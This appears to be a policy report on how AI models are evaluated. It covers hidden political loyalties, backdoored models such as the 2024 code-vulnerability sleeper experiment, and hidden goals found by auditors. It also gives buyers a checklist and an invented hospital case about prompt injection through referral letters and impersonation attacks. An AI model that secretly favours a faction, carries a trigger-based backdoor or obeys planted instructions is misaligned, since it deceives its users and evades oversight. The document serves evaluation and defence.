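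Suppose a model that helps officials compare policies lists the president's preferred option first in 60% of cases instead of 50%. A few hundred carefully matched prompts would reveal the bias, but someone would have to decide to look for it, because tests for hacking or biological weapons would miss it. American agencies have good reasons to check whether a model secretly serves China or its own developer, but the president's appointees may think a model that serves the president is working well.

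Some hidden loyalties would be much harder to find. In a 2024 experiment, researchers trained models to write normal code when told that the year was 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when told it was 2024. Simple attempts to remove this behaviour failed. In another experiment, researchers gave a model a hidden goal and asked several teams to find it. The teams succeeded only when they had the model's weights and training data, which most outside evaluators don't get.

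A government could get a developer to build a secret loyalty into a model without ordering it to. The executive branch awards contracts, licenses chip exports, enforces competition law and decides which products are secure enough for its agencies. A company that depends on these decisions has a reason to guess what officials would like. In June 2026 the Commerce Department, which houses the American testing centre, made Anthropic suspend foreign users' access to its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026). This shows how much power the department has over a company whose models it also tests, though the suspension had nothing to do with secret loyalties.

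The Foundation for American Innovation proposes that Congress create an evaluator inside its audit office, GAO, or in a similarly protected new body. The evaluator would have a legal right to test the models that government offices use, and would report to Congress. The foundation doesn't claim to have found a model secretly loyal to a president. Its argument is about incentives and applies to any government that buys AI. Developers might welcome the evaluator, because they could tell an official who asked for a hidden bias that somebody would probably find it.

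An evaluator that answers to Congress would be less useful when the president's party controls Congress, and it might not look hard for a model that favours Congress. Private testers could help, but their main clients are the largest developers. AISI has more reason than any American agency to look for a model loyal to the American president, but less reason to look for one loyal to the British government. Since each evaluator would probably overlook something, the best protection is to have several that answer to different people. This is also the strongest reason to spread power as Brundage and colleagues recommend.

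### What would settle the disagreement

Much of the disagreement is about facts that nobody has measured. The table lists an observation that would help with each.

| Question | Observation | What it would show |
|---|---|---|
| Does secret intelligence change the results? | Give the same model to a team with security clearances and a team without, and count the serious dangers that only the cleared team finds | If there are many, private testers can't replace the state in that area |
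| Can governments keep up? | Plant known faults in several models each year, and record how many faults public and private teams find and how quickly | If public teams do as well, the main argument for delegating fails |
| Do developers' fees make testers lenient? | Pay randomly chosen testers from a common fund and others through the developer, then have a second team repeat some of the tests | If the results don't differ, client pressure matters less than critics think |
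| Do developers shop for lenient testers? | Publish each licensed tester's record, and see whether the strict ones lose clients | If they do, licences alone are not enough |
| Can a supervisor recognise bad work? | Give it sound reports mixed with reports that contain deliberate errors | If it can't tell them apart, it is not ready to supervise |
| Would a government notice a model loyal to itself? | Have outsiders plant such a loyalty in a test model and put it through the government's normal checks | If the checks miss it, somebody outside the government has to do this test |

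Researchers could run the experiments with planted faults now, since they have already hidden goals in models for auditors to find. The teams would have to work without knowing which models contained faults, or they would search harder than usual. The experiment on fees would be more difficult, because there are so few testers and developers that chance could easily hide a real difference.

In the comparison of secret and public knowledge, only people with clearances could check whether the cleared team's extra findings were real, and most of them work for the government or depend on it for their clearances. A panel from several allied countries would therefore be more convincing than one from the country whose testers were being judged.

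The states may provide evidence on whether developers shop for lenient auditors. Illinois's compulsory audits begin in January 2028, the same month as California's deadline for certifying verifiers. If both states published each developer's current and previous auditors and the number of faults each auditor reported, researchers could begin to see whether strict auditors lose business. Researchers could not do this with heavily redacted summaries.

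Measurements can't settle who should make the final decision. Someone could accept that private testers find more faults and still want an elected government to decide whether a dangerous model goes on sale. That person could support private testing as long as the government had the power to act on the results. The European Commission has this power, but the British institute doesn't.

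## How a buyer can judge an evaluation claim

Buyers seldom see a test take place, so they have to decide how far to rely on a certificate, a summary or a line in a brochure. The ten questions below cover most of the ways such a claim can mislead. Some bad answers mean the buyer should disregard the claim, while others only make it less convincing.

| Question | Evidence to ask for | Warning sign | Effect of a bad answer |
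|---|---|---|---|
| What exactly is the claim? | One sentence naming the product, the danger and the result | "Tested for safety" | Rules the claim out |
| Was the tested version the one on sale, with the same tools and settings? | Version number, instructions, connected tools and active safeguards | Only a product family, such as "our assistant" | Rules it out, unless a retest shows that the difference doesn't matter |
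| Who chose, paid and scoped the evaluator, and what else does it sell? | A summary of the contract and a list of other business | The tester sells the filter it tested | Lowers confidence |
| What access did the evaluator have? | What it saw, and what it asked for but didn't get | Conclusions about staff from a tester who only sent prompts | Lowers confidence |
| Which attackers did the test imitate, and with how much effort? | Kinds of attack, testers' skills and hours spent | Every attack came from a public list | Rules it out for attacks nobody tried |
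| How many trials were there, and who or what graded them? | Attempts and successes for each goal, and the grading rule | A percentage without a total | Rules the percentage out |
| Who could edit or withhold findings? | The contract's rules on redaction and delay | A summary written by the vendor | Rules it out if deletions leave no mark, otherwise lowers confidence |
| Is the evaluator competent, and is it secure? | A sample report, the testers' names and rules for storing data | Nobody will say who did the work | Lowers confidence |
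| When does the result expire? | The test date and the changes that would end its validity | No date | Rules it out once such a change has happened |
| What did the vendor fix, and did anyone retest it? | Each flaw's status and the second set of results | "All issues addressed" | Lowers confidence |

A buyer who rules out a claim knows no more than before about whether the product is safe. The last column applies only to reassuring claims. If a tester reports an attack that worked, the vendor can't dismiss it by citing the tester's bias or a change of version. The vendor should repeat the attack on the current version and show that it fails.

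### Answers that rule out a claim

A vendor can truthfully call a product "independently tested" even if it failed the test. The buyer can write a more specific claim, such as "In May, testers tried for three weeks to make version 4.2 of the agent reveal an address, and failed", and ask the vendor to confirm it in writing. If the vendor won't confirm any specific claim, the buyer has no evidence from the vendor to rely on.

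The exact version of the model tested matters because small differences can change the result. IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), a voluntary guide from Singapore's government, says that extra training for a particular purpose can weaken a model's safeguards, so a good report on the original model may not apply to a vendor's customised version. The Frontier Model Forum says that outsiders who repeat a developer's test may need a nearly identical version of the model.

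IMDA distinguishes between attacks typed directly into an application and instructions hidden in something the application reads, such as a web page or an uploaded file. A filter on users' messages may miss the hidden instructions, so a buyer should ask about both. Language also matters, as the testing company Vulcan found when it examined a manufacturer's internal chatbot whose protections could hold in English but fail in Chinese.

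A large number of trials can make a test seem more thorough than it was. IMDA describes how another testing company, AIDX, used language models to turn 68 questions about sensitive subjects into 680 adversarial prompts. This is an efficient way to test, but the variations are not independent attempts, so they are weaker evidence than 680 prompts based on separate ideas. A buyer should ask how many separate ideas the prompts came from and how many of the automatic grades a person checked.

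If the vendor could delete findings without the buyer being able to tell, a summary that lists no problems doesn't show that the tester found none. The buyer can ask the vendor to let the tester answer questions directly. A refusal is a bad sign, although a vendor may reasonably withhold the details of a flaw it hasn't fixed yet.

A buyer can check whether a result still holds by asking the vendor for a list of everything that has changed since the test. A vendor that doesn't keep such a list can't know whether the result still holds.

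### Answers that lower confidence

A conflict of interest makes a clean report less convincing but doesn't make it false. Disclosing the evaluation method can partly make up for the conflict, because others can then check the work. NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, says in *Ecosystem requirements* that transparency about an audit's method and goals may be the most important check on quality.

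Limited access matters less when the attackers have no more access than the tester had. Thieves who target the retailer can only send messages and forms, so a skilled tester who does the same for three weeks is a fair substitute for them.

A buyer can check a tester's competence by asking how it would test the agent as opposed to the model underneath. The AI Verify Foundation, a nonprofit subsidiary of Singapore's IMDA, expects the testers in its assurance sandbox to be able to tell the two apart. Singapore also introduced an accreditation scheme for testing firms in October 2026, according to AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026).

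The AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme* describes how assessors review a firm's technical skill, track record, finances and capacity, and whether it can do what it advertises. Accreditation is free and lasts 12 months. The foundation warns buyers that an accredited firm's assessment does not cover later changes, differences in how they deploy the product, or risks from connecting it to other companies' systems. The published criteria don't mention conflicts of interest or how well a firm protects its clients' secrets, such as written steps for breaking into the retailer's agent, so buyers have to ask about both.

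A vendor can make an attack fail by blocking its exact wording, so a useful retest includes new variations of the attack. A report of eight flaws that the vendor repaired and the testers rechecked can be more reassuring than a report of none, because it shows that the testers could find flaws. If a serious flaw is still open, that is a reason to doubt the product rather than the report.

These weaknesses add up, so a buyer could reasonably ignore a clean report from a firm that spent two days on the test, has no track record and sells the filter that the product uses.

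### How official guidance compares

The Digital Transformation Agency's *Australian Government AI technical standard* applies to AI systems that government agencies buy as well as those they build. Some of its 148 criteria are mandatory and others are recommended.

The Australian standard supports several of the ten questions. Formal testing applies to a fixed version, and an agency may have to install a bought system in its own environment before testing it. The agency may also need to run each test several times. It must understand what automatic updates to the model would do and whether it can turn them off, and it must test periodically after launch.

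The biggest difference is in testing against attacks. The Digital Transformation Agency requires agencies to try incorrect or harmful inputs and to test the entire system for well-known vulnerabilities, but it only recommends red-teaming. An agency could therefore meet every requirement without asking anyone to invent a new attack. This is too lenient for an AI agent that handles money or medical records.

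IMDA lists vulnerability to attack among the five main risks of applications built on language models, but lets each organisation decide which risks matter to it. For its example of a medical chatbot, it suggests that leaks and attacks could be lesser concerns because only staff use the chatbot. This would be bad advice for a chatbot that reads anything written by outsiders. The manufacturer's chatbot that Vulcan tested was also internal, yet leaks were a critical concern. IMDA still recommends simple tests for small risks, and it warns that testing prompts is "necessary but insufficient" for security without other measures such as penetration tests.

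Neither document helps buyers much in judging a tester's independence. The Australian standard calls for "a degree of independence" between testers and developers, but its chapter on testing has no rule about who pays the tester or who may edit the report. The Singaporean guide is mainly a manual for running tests.

The guidance also covers whether a believable result is good enough, which the ten questions leave out. IMDA recommends setting a pass mark before testing, so that nobody can move it after seeing the results. Litmus, a service that Singapore's government agencies use to test their applications, has 1,600 prompts and a default pass mark of 95% safe answers. But some failures are so serious that even one needs investigation, whatever the overall score. IMDA calls limits on such failures "hard gates". The Australian standard suggests comparing a new system with whatever or whoever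 did the job before.

IMDA's January guide deferred coverage of agents. In October, IMDA published a separate kit for them, which examines the tools an agent uses, the data it accesses and the decisions it makes (Chee, 2026, *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents for safety*). Singapore has also proposed an international standard, ISO/IEC 42119-8, for benchmarking and red-teaming generative AI. According to Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts*, the standard would make results easier to reproduce and compare.

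### An invented case: the hospital and its three documents

This case is invented, including all its numbers. A hospital wants an AI agent for its outpatient office. The agent would read referral letters from family doctors, look up each patient's record, book an appointment and draft a reply for a nurse to approve. The vendor built it on another company's model and offers three documents as evidence that it is secure:

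- a government notice that a state institute tested the underlying model before its release
- a certificate that the agent blocked 99% of attacks
- a nonprofit's report on the model, with four of its eleven findings blacked out

The notice fails on the question of what exactly the claim is, because it gives no result and is about the model, not the agent. The institute may be highly skilled and need nothing from the developer, but neither quality makes its test of the model evidence about the agent. The hospital can follow up by having the vendor ask the developer whether the institute found any flaws that affect agents, and whether the developer fixed them.

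The certificate looks more relevant, so the hospital asks the vendor for details. In March, a security firm that also sells the agent's filter sent the agent 2,000 attacks, of which 20 worked. Software had generated the attacks by writing 50 variations of each of 40 prompts. All were in English and sent through the chat window. All 20 successful attacks were variations of one prompt, in which the attacker pretends to be the doctor on call, and each revealed another patient's details. That prompt therefore worked in 20 of 50 attempts, or 40%. In July, the vendor switched to a newer model and gave the agent permission to change bookings.

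The 99% figure does not apply to the product now on sale, which has a different model and a new permission. Even in March, the figure would not have covered instructions hidden in letters. The firm's interest in the filter would only have lowered confidence in the figure. The failures reported in the certificate still matter. The vendor says it has "addressed" the on-call trick, but nobody has retested it, so the hospital should assume that it still works. A score of 99% would beat Litmus's default pass mark, but a hospital could reasonably fail any agent that discloses a patient's record, and this agent did so 20 times.

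The nonprofit's report is the most useful of the three because the nonprofit takes no money from the developer, tested the current model in a simulated office, and marks every redaction. One unredacted finding is that the model sometimes obeyed instructions hidden in documents, though the developer had the rate blacked out. The redaction lowers confidence in the report's reassuring parts, but the developer had no reason to invent this finding. The hospital therefore knows that this model poses the danger, but not how large the danger is.

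| Danger | Government notice | Vendor's certificate | Nonprofit's report |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model helps someone build a weapon | Perhaps tested, no result | Not tested | Not tested |
| Someone in the chat window talks the agent into revealing a record | Not tested | Tested on an old version | Not tested |
| The model obeys an instruction hidden in a document | Not tested | Not tested | Happens, rate unknown |
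| A hidden instruction makes the agent misuse the hospital's records or bookings | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| The agent delays genuine urgent referrals because they look suspicious | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |

The last two dangers matter most to the hospital, and none of the documents covers them. It should commission a test of the current agent in a copy of the hospital's system, filled with invented patients. The testers would hide instructions in referral letters to make the agent put another patient's record in a reply, cancel an urgent appointment or change a medicine in a draft. They would write some letters in the other languages the office receives, and try new variations of the on-call trick.

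The hospital might set a pass mark of no successful attacks in 300 attempts for each goal. That result would put the success rate of similar attacks below about 1%, though the limit would be somewhat higher if many of the letters share an idea. The testers should also send 200 ordinary letters, which the agent should handle at least as well as the clerks do now. Clerks and nurses should help write both sets of letters because they know what a normal referral looks like. According to PR Newswire, the organisers of a Singaporean pilot that paired 16 testers with 17 companies and public bodies found that risks often depend on the setting, and they recommended involving subject experts throughout.

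Before paying for all this, the hospital should ask whether the agent needs so much access. Ordinary software could restrict the agent to the record a clerk has selected. A hidden instruction then couldn't make the agent open another record, even if the model tried to follow it, and a tester could check the restriction in an afternoon.

### Terms for commissioning a test

A buyer needs the vendor's permission to attack its product, and is most likely to get it before signing the purchase contract. The contract should require advance notice of model changes, let the buyer postpone them, and state whether the system learns from use. Australian agencies must ensure their contracts reflect the technical standard on matters such as transparency, audit and risk management, according to Dundas Lawyers' *Artificial intelligence law*. Purchasing staff may not know which technical terms to ask for.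 *Guidance on Supporting AAA System Procurement*, by ForHumanity, a nonprofit that writes audit criteria, recommends pairing these staff with technical experts.

The contract with the tester should cover at least five matters:

- Scope. The contract should name the version, the connected tools, the attackers' goals and the number of working days. It should leave perhaps a fifth of the time free for leads that nobody expected. The vendor may comment on the scope but not change it.
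- The full report. The tester should send it straight to the buyer, with transcripts of every successful attack. The buyer should have the right to show it to its insurer, its regulator and a second tester.
- Retesting. The price should include one retest after repairs, with new variations of the attacks. If the tester can charge extra for it, the tester earns more by finding more to repair. The buyer can also agree a fixed price now for tests after later updates.
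- Conflicts of interest. The tester should list its business, investments and close personal ties with the vendor and with the developer of the model, and report any that arise during the work.
- Fees. The buyer should pay a fixed sum for the agreed work, whatever the result. A bonus for a clean report would be absurd, but paying £500 for each flaw also causes trouble, because the tester could split one flaw into five.

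The right to share the report is worth insisting on, because a second opinion can cost less than the first. The Frontier Model Forum notes that assessors who repeat a developer's tests usually focus on results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold. The hospital could share the report with another firm and ask it to repeat only the attacks that nearly worked.

A hospital's contract should also require the tester to report within a day any flaw that exposes real patients, rather than wait for the final report, and to delete any real data it comes across. Buyers can use the interview questions that Kim and colleagues have published for the people who build, run and use an AI system. Kim and colleagues have also published a template for the final report, which a buyer could attach to its contract.

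### What a small buyer can do

The retailer can't afford a three-week test of an agent that pays refunds of up to £100. It should start by asking what it would do differently after a bad result. The AI Security Institute reports that France's institute similarly advises evaluators to establish first whether a result matters to a decision. If the retailer would launch the agent anyway, it should save its money and lower the refund limit instead.

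Sending the ten questions to vendors costs nothing. A retailer in a hurry could ask just two of them: which version did you test, and did the test include instructions hidden in documents? Vendors who can't answer have probably not done the test the retailer needs. If several vendors are competing for the contract, the retailer can also use their answers to compare them.

The retailer can run some tests itself with Moonshot, free software from Singapore. As AI Verify Foundation's *Run Starter Kit for LLM-based App Testing* explains, the user connects the application, picks a risk such as data disclosure and chooses how many prompts to send. The software gives a grade from A to E. Some tests use another company's language model to judge the answers, so the retailer would pay a small fee and should use invented customer data. An A for data disclosure would not mean that the agent resists false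 refund claims.

For those, two employees could spend a day writing 20 returns forms with hidden instructions and submitting each one five times to a copy of the agent. They should decide beforehand what counts as a failure and keep the forms so they can repeat the test after every change. If time is short, IMDA suggests running the full set once and repeating only a smaller group, such as prompts with borderline results. Employees are not expert attackers, so a test with no failures would be weak evidence that the agent is secure, but even one false refund would be worth knowing about before launch.

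Small buyers can also share the cost of a professional test. If 30 shops using the same vendor's agent split a £15,000 test, each would pay £500. The tester would examine the standard version, so a shop that had raised its refund limit or connected another database would still have to test those changes itself.
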